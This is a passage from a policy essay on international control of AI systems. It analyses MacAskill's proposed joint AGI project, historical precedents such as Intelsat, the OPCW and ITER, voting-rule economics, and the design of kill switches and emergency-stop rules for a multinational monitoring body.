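The Europeans accepted these terms because they lacked the technology for a rival system, but they obtained a promise to renegotiate later. The new talks began in 1969, Japan and Australia proposed a compromise the next year, and the final agreements took effect in February 1973. The agreements capped the US share at 40 percent regardless of usage and gave each country one vote in a new assembly. Management passed from Comsat to Intelsat itself in a transition that lasted until 1979. The other members therefore needed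 almost nine years to end the American majority and about fifteen to end American management.

The United States agreed to this partly because it expected its technical lead to shrink anyway and cared most about early choices such as the type of satellite. Forethought points out that the United States might refuse a similar bargain over AI if it expected its lead to grow. An institution that accepts a dominant supplier state for the time being should therefore write the later maximum share and its date into the treaty, because the result of any later negotiation would depend on the other members' bargaining power at that time.

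### MacAskill's plan for a joint AGI project

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill uses Intelsat as the model for a far more ambitious project, in which several governments would jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. He calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

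The project would have nine founders. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Members would agree to stop training the most advanced models outside the project and would pay one or more companies to train them within it. Other countries, including China, could join as ordinary members.

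Only countries could vote, and their votes would depend on how much equity they held. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent together. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", mainly meaning that they do not train such models themselves. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

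A simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include the choice of company, the limits on the values the AI is trained to have, and whether to deploy a model or release its weights. MacAskill suggests that the limits on values should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person, so the members would have to audit it for secret loyalties.

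He would also split the computing power, with half in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and decryption would again require six of the nine.

MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he thinks it would not join otherwise. In his view, the likely alternative is American dominance without partners, whether the government or private companies develop the technology. He considers a UN-led project more legitimate but less feasible, since it could stall in the Security Council and would require more concessions to authoritarian states.

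### Whether 52 percent amounts to control

One of MacAskill's aims is to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, but he also writes that under his plan "the US still controls the vast majority of what happens". The aim and the plan are consistent only if the limits on major decisions hold.

With 52 percent of the votes, the United States would win every ordinary vote alone. MacAskill's examples of major decisions do not include the annual budget, the choice of director or the appointment of security staff. These would presumably need only a simple majority, although the members could add them to the list of major decisions. They are important matters. The head of security, for example, has considerable influence over whether a kill switch works.

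To pass a major decision, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote, a little under a third of the votes it does not hold. Intelsat required another 12.5 points, also a little under a third of the votes held by others. The eight other founders would hold 15 points together, so they could supply the 14.7 on their own only if nearly all of them agreed, but ordinary members could also contribute votes.

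This assumes that every share carries a vote, which may not be true. Companies and individuals can't vote, and MacAskill leaves it unclear whether countries in good standing can vote if they haven't joined. If the project counts only the shares that carry votes, the American share rises:

| Shares without a vote | US share of the remaining votes |
|---|---|
| None | 52.0% |
| The 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% |
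| The 23% for sale | 67.5% |
| Both | 77.6% |

In the last two rows, the United States has more than two thirds of the votes and no longer needs any other country's support. Its share could reach 67.5 percent if companies bought all of the 23 percent, or on the project's first day, before anyone had bought any of it. Many of the most important choices, including which company to hire, would come early. The project could prevent the United States from reaching two thirds alone by measuring the majority against all the equity, including shares that nobody has bought or that carry no vote.

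Without this condition, the consent of six founders would be the only remaining limit. MacAskill includes it in his main proposal but leaves it out of the draft treaty in his appendix, which may be an oversight. Under the draft as written, the United States could decide the AI's values alone once its share of the votes passed two thirds.

The physical safeguards also depend on the United States. It would host half of the computers, and the companies MacAskill gives as examples (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) are American or have an American parent. If the US government seized the data centres on its territory while the model was running, it could copy the weights from memory without the other founders' parts. The kill switches might still help if somebody used them before American engineers disconnected them. But if each founder can use them alone, any of nine governments can cut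 the project off.

The United States would effectively control the project, though its allies could block a few decisions. That power may still be worth having, since allies have none over an American company or a purely American government project. They also have more to bargain with than they had in 1964, because the production of advanced chips depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML that nobody can currently replace. MacAskill wants the other democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate. If they could bring the American share down to 49 percent, with every other share carrying a vote, the United States would need a partner even to approve the budget.

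### Money, directors, staff and headquarters

States have often put pressure on international bodies without winning a vote. In October 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14. The United States, which paid 22 percent of the budget, stopped its payments at once because American laws from the 1990s required it to. UNESCO froze hiring and cut programmes. The admission stood, but the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, warned the Palestinians that applying to other UN agencies would benefit nobody. The loss of a fifth of one agency's income can influence decisions at others.

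The monitoring body could limit this danger by capping each member's contribution, as the UN does at 22 percent, and by collecting several years' contributions in advance. In the earlier example, the largest funder pays 40 percent. If it left, the other six would each have to pay two thirds more to maintain the budget. A reserve covering one year of computers and analysts would give them time to decide whether to pay more.

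A state can also put pressure on a joint body through its director, even where every state has an equal vote. José Bustani of Brazil was the first head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, and its members re-elected him unanimously in 2000. In 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and campaigned for his removal. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the organisation, which would have meant chemical weapons inspections there and might have weakened the case for war. That April the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

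An international labour tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded Bustani damages, but by then he had a successor. Because abstentions didn't count, the votes of about half the members present were enough to dismiss him. A safer rule would require the votes of two thirds of all members, allow dismissal only for reasons listed in the treaty, and let a tribunal review the case before the dismissal takes effect. Limiting directors to a single long term would also help, since they wouldn't need any government's support for reappointment.

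Staff whom governments lend, or second, may depend on those governments for their next job. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet translator on secondment to the UN, applied for asylum in the United States in February 1983. His supervisors wanted to keep him, but the UN let his contract expire that December. The UN's administrative tribunal upheld the decision, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice declined to overturn the tribunal's ruling. A seconded data scientist at the monitoring body would know that refusing an instruction from their government could end their career at home and perhaps at the body too.

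Secondment can make spying easier, as it may have done at UNSCOM. It also gives more influence to countries that can afford to lend staff. In 1997, after complaints from developing countries, the UN General Assembly decided to phase out most of the staff that governments provided free of charge.

Paying staff directly doesn't remove national loyalty, however. Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat, led the UN's economic and social department until 2017 as a UN official rather than a secondee. He later said on Chinese television that he had ordered a Uyghur activist out of a UN meeting, and that a Chinese UN official must defend China's national interests. The monitoring body should therefore extend the two-nationality rule for its machine room to other sensitive work, and should not always reserve the post of chief data scientist for the same country.

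The state that hosts the headquarters can control who attends. In November 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, who wanted to address the General Assembly in New York. The other members considered this a breach of the 1947 agreement on the UN's headquarters and moved the debate to Geneva, where Arafat spoke in December. A monitoring body could not move a machine room within weeks, as the UN moved that debate. The host could shape an audit by refusing visas to two of the body's auditors, so the body should have the right to hold audits at a second site with an identical copy of the system.

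### Other forms of institution

Governments and researchers have proposed several alternatives to joint ownership, mostly for regulating AI in general. One is a central agency that sets standards and checks whether countries and companies meet them. It could build a permanent staff of inspectors, and small states without their own experts would have access to the results. But it would also give states that want to influence the results a single place to apply pressure, and it would have to resolve well all the questions above about votes, budgets and directors.

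In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues suggested an international organisation that would certify countries, instead of companies, for regulating their AI developers to an agreed standard. Certified countries could then refuse goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and stop exporting chips to them. The International Civil Aviation Organization already does something similar. Its auditors examine how well governments supervise their airlines, while each government inspects the airlines itself.

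Certification spares companies from opening their secrets to foreign inspectors and leaves room for different national laws. But it is a rather weak defence against capture, because it relies on the supplier state to check its own companies. A country with a very large market would also have less to fear from losing its certificate, since the others would hesitate to stop trading with it.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, combined several of these ideas in 2025. He proposed an international agency to harmonise and monitor national rules, backed by an agreement that only countries with approved rules may import advanced chips. The United States and its allies would train the most advanced models together in a public-private partnership. He argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one state or by large technology companies. Like MacAskill's plan,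 it would give American allies some influence over development. Countries outside the alliance would depend on a bloc of suppliers instead of a single state. The bloc would probably be harder for any one government to misuse, but also harder to replace.

Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy expert, favours a network of national institutes over a single central body. Governments have built part of such a network by linking their AI testing centres in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and some also cooperate in pairs. On 12 November 2026 Britain and Norway agreed to share their methods for testing AI and their knowledge of its risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

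A network can start work quickly and has no headquarters or director for one state to capture. If the monitoring body wanted five independent audits of its model, it could ask five of these institutes. But each institute answers to its own government and can refuse. The British-Norwegian statement creates no legal obligations and makes cooperation depend on available resources. Unless the monitoring body had a contract with an institute, the institute might easily drop an audit that was about to embarrass an ally of its government.

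The monitoring body could combine these forms by owning its system jointly, buying only from suppliers in certified countries and having national institutes audit the model. Of the three, joint ownership probably protects best against capture by one state, because it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the supplier state's regulators.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published an appeal with leaders or ministers from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they asked companies to accept mandatory testing of their most advanced models before release, and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore a new international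 institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day but noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The absence of the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, matters most because an agency without them would have few of the strongest models to inspect.

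Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits, Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) reported in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the reporters he heard from the American president that only beating China mattered.

Three of the missing countries, the United Kingdom, France and Japan, soon signed a related declaration in Paris on 9 November, along with six other countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a shared public collection. The United States, China and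 India did not sign.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He was speaking at the end of a summit in Barbados that the UN had organised with the Barbadian government. His proposals included common approaches to testing, independent evaluation and support for countries that lack the means, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted the framework within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

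Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue this. For that reason, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues consider the choice of the next secretary-general critical in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026). The UN can at least claim broad participation. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, had never taken part in a discussion on AI.

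The US government prefers voluntary commitments from companies. On 29 September, President Trump and six large American technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) wrote that the message to the companies was to press ahead and police themselves. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

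These initiatives all concern advanced AI in general, and none sets out how an international court or inspectorate should choose, check or control the AI it uses. Some could still help indirectly. For example, the monitoring body could use the shared evaluations promised in Paris to compare suppliers, though these would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and probably not on whether a model favours one state. The American accord would help less, because its audits are meant to satisfy American companies and officials, and an institution's foreign members have no part in them.

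Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the proposal closest to an institution's own needs. Asked at the summit whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that this had to be a condition of the sale. An institution could put the same condition in its contracts. This would let members stop a system they no longer trusted, but it would not help them if the supplier state cut off access.

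## The cost and delay of joint decisions

If the monitoring body's seven states had a kill switch for their AI system, they would still have to agree on who may use it. If all seven must consent, a faulty model might run for weeks while the last government decides. Letting any one state use the switch could end the fault within the hour, but it would also let a government halt the body's work whenever it dislikes the findings. The states face the same problem with updates, audits and contracts, though it develops more slowly.

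### Two costs of a voting rule

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out a general way to choose such rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They divide a member's costs from joint decisions into two parts. External costs are the harm it expects from the actions of others. Decision-making costs are the costs of taking part, mostly the time and effort of reaching agreement.

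The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* describes two costs that depend on *k*, the number of members who must agree. The external cost C(*k*) falls as *k* rises and reaches zero when everyone must agree, because each member can then block anything that would hurt it. The decision-making cost D(*k*) rises with *k*. The best rule for a member is the *k* that minimizes C(*k*) + D(*k*).

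External costs are highest when any one member can commit the whole group. In Buchanan and Tullock's example, a town taxes everyone to repair a street whenever one resident asks. Each resident pays only a small part of the cost of repairing their own street, so the town repairs far too many streets. The monitoring body would have the same problem if any state could order satellite pictures of its neighbours at the common expense.

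Decision-making costs rise steeply as the voting rule approaches unanimity. If an update needs five of the seven states and one asks too much for its vote, the others can turn to another state. If it needs all seven, no state can be replaced, so each can gain by holding out. The last state to sign might ask for a hosting contract or the right to name the chief data scientist. Buchanan and Tullock also count the bargains that members fail to reach, and think these could make the decision-making costs of unanimity almost infinite in a large group.

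The best voting rule depends on the decision. Members will want something close to a veto over decisions that could severely damage them, but will accept a smaller majority for routine ones. The monitoring body might therefore require six votes to release pictures of a member's secret bases, but fewer to fix a security hole. Some states may prefer to stay outside and accept the disadvantages of acting alone unless they get something close to a veto.

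The model assumes that members choose the rule before they know who will be on the winning side, but the seven states already know quite a lot about that. The supplier state can guess that many votes will concern its own company, and a state with a hundred launchers has more to fear from a stricter AI model than a state with none. They will disagree about the best *k*, so they have to bargain over the rule itself. A state that has captured the system also gains from every week of delay, whereas in the voting model delay is only a loss.

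### The joint-decision trap

In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1988) tried to explain why the European Community kept policies that disappointed nearly everyone. He pointed to two conditions: national governments made the Community's decisions themselves, and they had to agree unanimously or nearly so.

When governments first negotiate a common policy, each can go its own way if the talks fail, so they will sign only if they all expect to gain. Once adopted, the policy stays in force until they agree to change it. A single government that still likes the policy can therefore block any reform, even as changing circumstances make the policy less suitable.

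Farm policy was the most expensive example. The European Community bought surplus produce at guaranteed prices far above those on the world market, so farmers kept producing more. The subsidies rose from just over 6 billion ECU in 1976, about three quarters of the Community's budget, to 16.5 billion in 1984. (The ECU was the accounting currency that preceded the euro.) In the spring of 1984, with the budget in deficit, the governments finally agreed on fairly generous limits on milk production. The unanimity rule was not the only cause, since West Germany, one of the two large net contributors, had itself insisted on high prices to protect its farmers.

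Joint decisions become a trap when they produce poor results but every government with the power to change the system prefers the current one to the alternatives. Scharpf saw no gradual way out. Governments would have to accept a large reform with short-term losses or wait for a crisis.

The monitoring body could get stuck in the same way. Suppose it adopts a model that recognises every launcher now in use, and that replacing the model takes six of the seven votes. Two years later, one state introduces a new launcher that the model misses. That state has a strong reason to keep the old model and needs only one ally to block a replacement. It would then get what it would have got from steering, even though nobody had tampered with anything.

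Members may also lose the ability to act separately. If the other states closed their own image-analysis offices when the body opened, they can't easily make up for what its model misses. Scharpf says his argument doesn't cover organisations that members can leave very easily, which is another reason to give every state its own copy of the pictures. He also thinks that governments reach better results when they treat a decision as a shared problem than when they trade concessions. But he thinks mutual distrust easily destroys this attitude, and there will be plenty of distrust among the members of a body that monitors missiles.

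### Deadlines in inspection treaties

Arms control treaties provide for some of the fastest joint decisions that states have accepted, at least on paper. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member may demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' warning before the inspectors arrive. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires three quarters of all its members to vote against the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

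The council has 41 members, so opponents need 31 votes to block an inspection. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. A member that abstains, or can't reach its foreign ministry overnight, in effect helps the inspection go ahead.

The inspectors may still have to wait after they land. Even if the inspected state accepts the site boundary that the accuser requested, it has up to 24 hours to confirm this, according to the text on the Federation of American Scientists' website. If the two sides disagree about the boundary, the convention allows up to 108 hours between arrival and access.

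Under the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a state that requests an inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the council's 51 members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The council must decide within 96 hours. The accused state hears of the request within six hours and then has 72 hours to explain itself. If the council approves, the inspection team must arrive within six days of the request.

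The inspectors report within 25 days and then continue unless a majority of the council votes to stop them within 72 hours. If they recommend ending the inspection early, it ends unless two thirds of the council object. Drilling needs a majority in favour because it is more intrusive. No council has used these rules, because the treaty is not in force.

IAEA inspectors don't need a vote before each visit. The agency's 1997 model protocol, reprinted in a briefing book by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), gives them access to a nuclear site on 24 hours' notice. If they are already inspecting the site, they need give only two hours' notice to see another building there, or less in exceptional cases. At the end of 2025 the protocol was in force for 144 states and Euratom, the EU's nuclear organisation.

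The agency must give written reasons for requesting access and, unless the state agrees otherwise, visit during working hours. If it doubts a state's declaration, it must normally hear the state's explanation before making the request, though it can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

| Decision | Deadline | Result if council members do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | 12 hours to object | The inspection goes ahead |
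| Start of a test-ban inspection | 96 hours to approve | No inspection |
| Continuation of a test-ban inspection | 72 hours to object | The inspectors continue |
| IAEA visit under the 1997 protocol | 24 or 2 hours' notice to the state | The inspectors can claim access |

### The inspection that nobody requests

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have instead asked for missions designed for each case, for instance in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

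Keeping the unused procedure ready takes work, and many members haven't done their part. By the end of May 2025, 51 states had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter their country, and 107 had no record of the radio frequencies inspectors could use. Another 20 had given incomplete visa information or none. The OPCW also has to keep training new people, since inspectors normally leave after at most seven years.

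Slow procedure probably did not deter states from requesting challenge inspections. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. A week passed between the chemical attack in Douma and the air strikes, which was enough time for the 12-hour vote and even the longest permitted wait at the border.

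A government that demands an inspection has to accuse another state by name. It may have to reveal secret intelligence, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The OPCW's staff can't make the demand for it, because only member states may start such an inspection, as the director-general reminded them in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

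The monitoring body should expect the same reluctance from its members. If stopping its AI system amounts to publicly accusing the supplier state, two members may notice a fault and keep quiet. They would find it easier to act if they needed only a technical reason, such as a mismatched hash, and didn't have to name a culprit. The body's own staff should also be able to propose a stop.

### How quickly software does harm

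A faulty software update can do its damage before a council can meet. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike distributed one and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and repairs took days because technicians had to restart many of them by hand. A council with 96 hours to vote could have taken about 74 times as long to withdraw the update.

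Governments can act just as fast through a supplier, as when Anthropic disabled its top models on the evening of the US order. Of the deadlines in the table, only the IAEA's two hours would have allowed a same-day response.

Some proposals for AI treaties set shorter deadlines than older treaties do. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer another member's questions about its compliance. The draft treaty in *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, from If Anyone Builds It, allows five days, on the grounds that digital developments can spread quickly. According to a note to the draft, even five days may be too long.

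Rules can also fall behind without any emergency. The EU's AI law places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari points out that this number stays fixed while the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, if it takes two years to change the number, those models will use 16 times as much computing power. The law allows updates but contains no formula to make them automatic.

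### ITER and the cost of building together

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, also has seven members: China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. In December 2003 the six parties of the time split evenly between France and Japan as the site, and they did not settle on France until June 2005. In return for giving way, Japan got a larger share of the jobs and contracts than of the costs, as well as European support for a Japanese director. This is the kind of reward for holding out that Buchanan and Tullock describe.

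When the members signed the ITER agreement in 2006, they planned to switch the reactor on in 2016. In July 2024 ITER's management proposed a new schedule in which research starts in 2034, at an extra cost of about €5 billion. The dates are not fully comparable, because the machine is now meant to be more complete when it starts.

Members contribute to ITER mostly by making parts at home, which gives each of them experience with the technology but also means that parts from several countries have to fit together. Some sections of the reactor's steel vessel arrived with edges that did not match the design, and cooling pipes developed cracks. The pandemic also caused delays, and nobody has built such a machine alone, so it's impossible to say how much delay joint control has caused. Dividing the manufacturing among the members probably made the delays worse. The monitoring body can avoid this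 problem by buying a working system, or having one team build it, instead of giving each state a piece of the software to write.

### Rules that save time

Members save the most time by settling a question before it becomes urgent. The IAEA's inspectors can act within hours because governments spent years negotiating the limits of the inspectors' powers. The monitoring body's council could likewise decide in advance that its duty officer may suspend the model for up to 24 hours if the running version doesn't match the approved one.

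Delegating power to one officer is safer in some ways than giving the same power to every state. Buchanan and Tullock reason that a town would waste less money if one commissioner ordered all the road repairs than if any resident could. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, adds that a dictator is the most efficient decision-maker if only the time and effort of deciding count, but one person's choices can harm everybody else. A state that won over the duty officer could switch the system off. The officer should therefore be able to suspend the model but not change it, and the post should rotate among nationalities.

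The council can also let a proposal pass unless members object. The IAEA made this change to how it appoints inspectors. Under its older agreements, an inspector could work in a country only after that country had accepted them. Under the 1997 protocol, the appointment stands unless the country rejects it within three months.

The difference between requiring votes in favour and requiring objections can be large when members are slow to reply. Suppose each of seven states has an independent 60 percent chance of answering within two days. If a harmless security fix needs five votes in favour, it has only a 42 percent chance of passing in time, even though nobody opposes it. If updates pass unless four states object, the fix always passes, but a harmful update that all seven states would have rejected also passes 29 percent of the time, because too few of them answer.

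The body could reduce that risk to 1.9 percent by sending the update to a full vote when any two members object. Treating silence as approval would still be a poor way to approve a whole new model, because a supplier state could release it during a holiday, and the smallest members, with one official for the whole subject, would be the most likely to miss the deadline.

Automatic expiry addresses the problem Scharpf describes, because an arrangement ends instead of continuing when members can't agree. Under the test-ban treaty, a temporary replacement for a broken monitoring station can last no more than a year unless the council and the states concerned renew it. The monitoring body could do the same with its supplier contract. If the contract ends after four years unless five states renew it, a state that benefits from an outdated model can no longer keep it by blocking a vote. But the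 body needs a replacement ready before the contract ends. Otherwise three states can cut off the system by refusing to renew, much as they could by refusing to extend an expiring software version.

When members act first and discuss later, somebody has to check whether they acted properly. After a challenge inspection, the OPCW's council would examine whether the accuser had abused its right to request one and, if so, whether it should pay some of the cost. Nobody knows how well this works, since no challenge inspection has ever taken place.

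### An emergency stop for the monitoring body

Suppose the monitoring body's model develops two real faults a year, and each does one unit of harm per hour until somebody stops the system. Any two members acting together can stop it within 2 hours, while a council vote takes 96. Letting two members stop the system prevents 94 hours of harm per fault, or 188 units of harm a year.

Two members will sometimes stop a healthy system. If this happens five times a year and the body loses 20 units each time through delayed findings and extra work, it loses 100 units in total. Even after this loss, it is 88 units better off than if it had waited for the council each time.

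More generally, let *r* be the number of real faults a year, *h* the harm each does per hour, *T* the hours a council vote takes and *t* the hours a quick stop takes. If there are *f* false stops a year and each costs *c*, the quick stop is worthwhile when

*r* × *h* × (*T* − *t*) > *f* × *c*

The next table changes one number at a time and shows where the advantage disappears.

| | In the example | The quick stop stops paying |
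|---|---|---|
| False stops a year | 5 | Above 9.4 |
| Cost of a false stop | 20 units | Above 37.6 units |
| Real faults a year | 2 | Below 1.06 |
| Harm per hour of a fault | 1 unit | Below 0.53 units |
| Time for a council vote | 96 hours | Below 52 hours |

The number of real faults is probably the hardest of these figures to estimate in advance, and a small error in the estimate can reverse the result. With one fault a year instead of two, the quick stop saves 94 units but loses 100. The members could also make the quick stop unnecessary by training their council to vote within two days.

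Other institutions would need quite different numbers. If an aid agency's AI system decides which families receive food, a false stop might leave thousands of people without a delivery, a harm of far more than 37.6 units. That agency should first reduce the harm from stops, for example by letting its staff keep delivering to families on the last approved list.

Two members may not be the best number either. In this table, the figures for one and three members are also invented, and the harm while waiting is the total for both faults.

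| Who can stop the system | Time needed | False stops a year | Harm while waiting | Cost of false stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 1 hour | 15 | 2 | 300 | 302 |
| Any two members | 2 hours | 5 | 4 | 100 | 104 |
| Any three members | 12 hours | 2 | 24 | 40 | 64 |
| The council | 96 hours | 0 | 192 | 0 | 192 |

The total falls and then rises, as Buchanan and Tullock's model predicts, and is lowest when three members must agree. But if three governments needed 48 hours to agree, their total would be 136 units and the two-member rule would be better. The body can find out how long agreement takes by holding drills, preferably some at night.

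### When members abuse the stop

All these figures are based on the assumption that false stops are honest mistakes. If two of the seven states are hostile to the body's work, a two-member rule lets them trigger a cut-off together, which neither could do alone. If each state has an independent 10 percent chance of being hostile, there is a 15 percent chance that at least two are, but only a 2.6 percent chance that at least three are.

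Two hostile states could make the system almost useless by repeatedly stopping it. If the council took 96 hours to restart it after each stop, and the states stopped it again two hours later, it would run for 2 hours out of every 98, or about 2 percent of the time.

A restart should require more votes than a stop, because a stop mostly causes delay, whereas a hasty restart could put a tampered model back into use. But if two states can stop the system and a restart takes six of the seven votes, those two states can keep it off indefinitely. In general, if *s* states can stop the system and *r* must agree to restart it, *s* hostile states can keep it off whenever *s* + *r* is more than 7. To prevent this, the restart threshold can be at most five if two members can stop the system, and at most four if a stop takes three.

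The body can also limit how long each stop lasts. After 96 hours, the previous approved version of the model would restart unless four states voted to extend the stop. The suspect version would stay off until five states approved it. Two hostile members could then force the body to use a slightly older model for a while, but could not leave it without one. If the older version had the same fault, the body would depend on the council to extend the stop before the 96 hours ran out.

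A yearly limit would prevent states from repeating stops endlessly. If each state may join two stops a year, two hostile states can cause only two, at a cost of 40 units. Seven states could cause at most seven stops, since each stop needs two states. An honest state might use up its allowance before a real fault occurs, so a stop that turns out to be justified shouldn't count towards the limit.

A single well-timed stop can still help a state that wants to move its launchers unseen, so the stop should halt only the model. The body should keep ordering pictures and sending copies to all seven states, and its analysts should examine the most urgent ones themselves. The hostile states would gain a few days before anyone examined the rest, but the pictures would still show the launchers.

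Auditors from states that took no part in an emergency stop should review it within a few weeks and publish their reasons. If they find that two members invented a fault, the council could charge those members for the lost work or suspend for a year their right to stop the system. An honest mistake should carry no penalty, because otherwise the emergency stop may go as unused as the challenge inspection.
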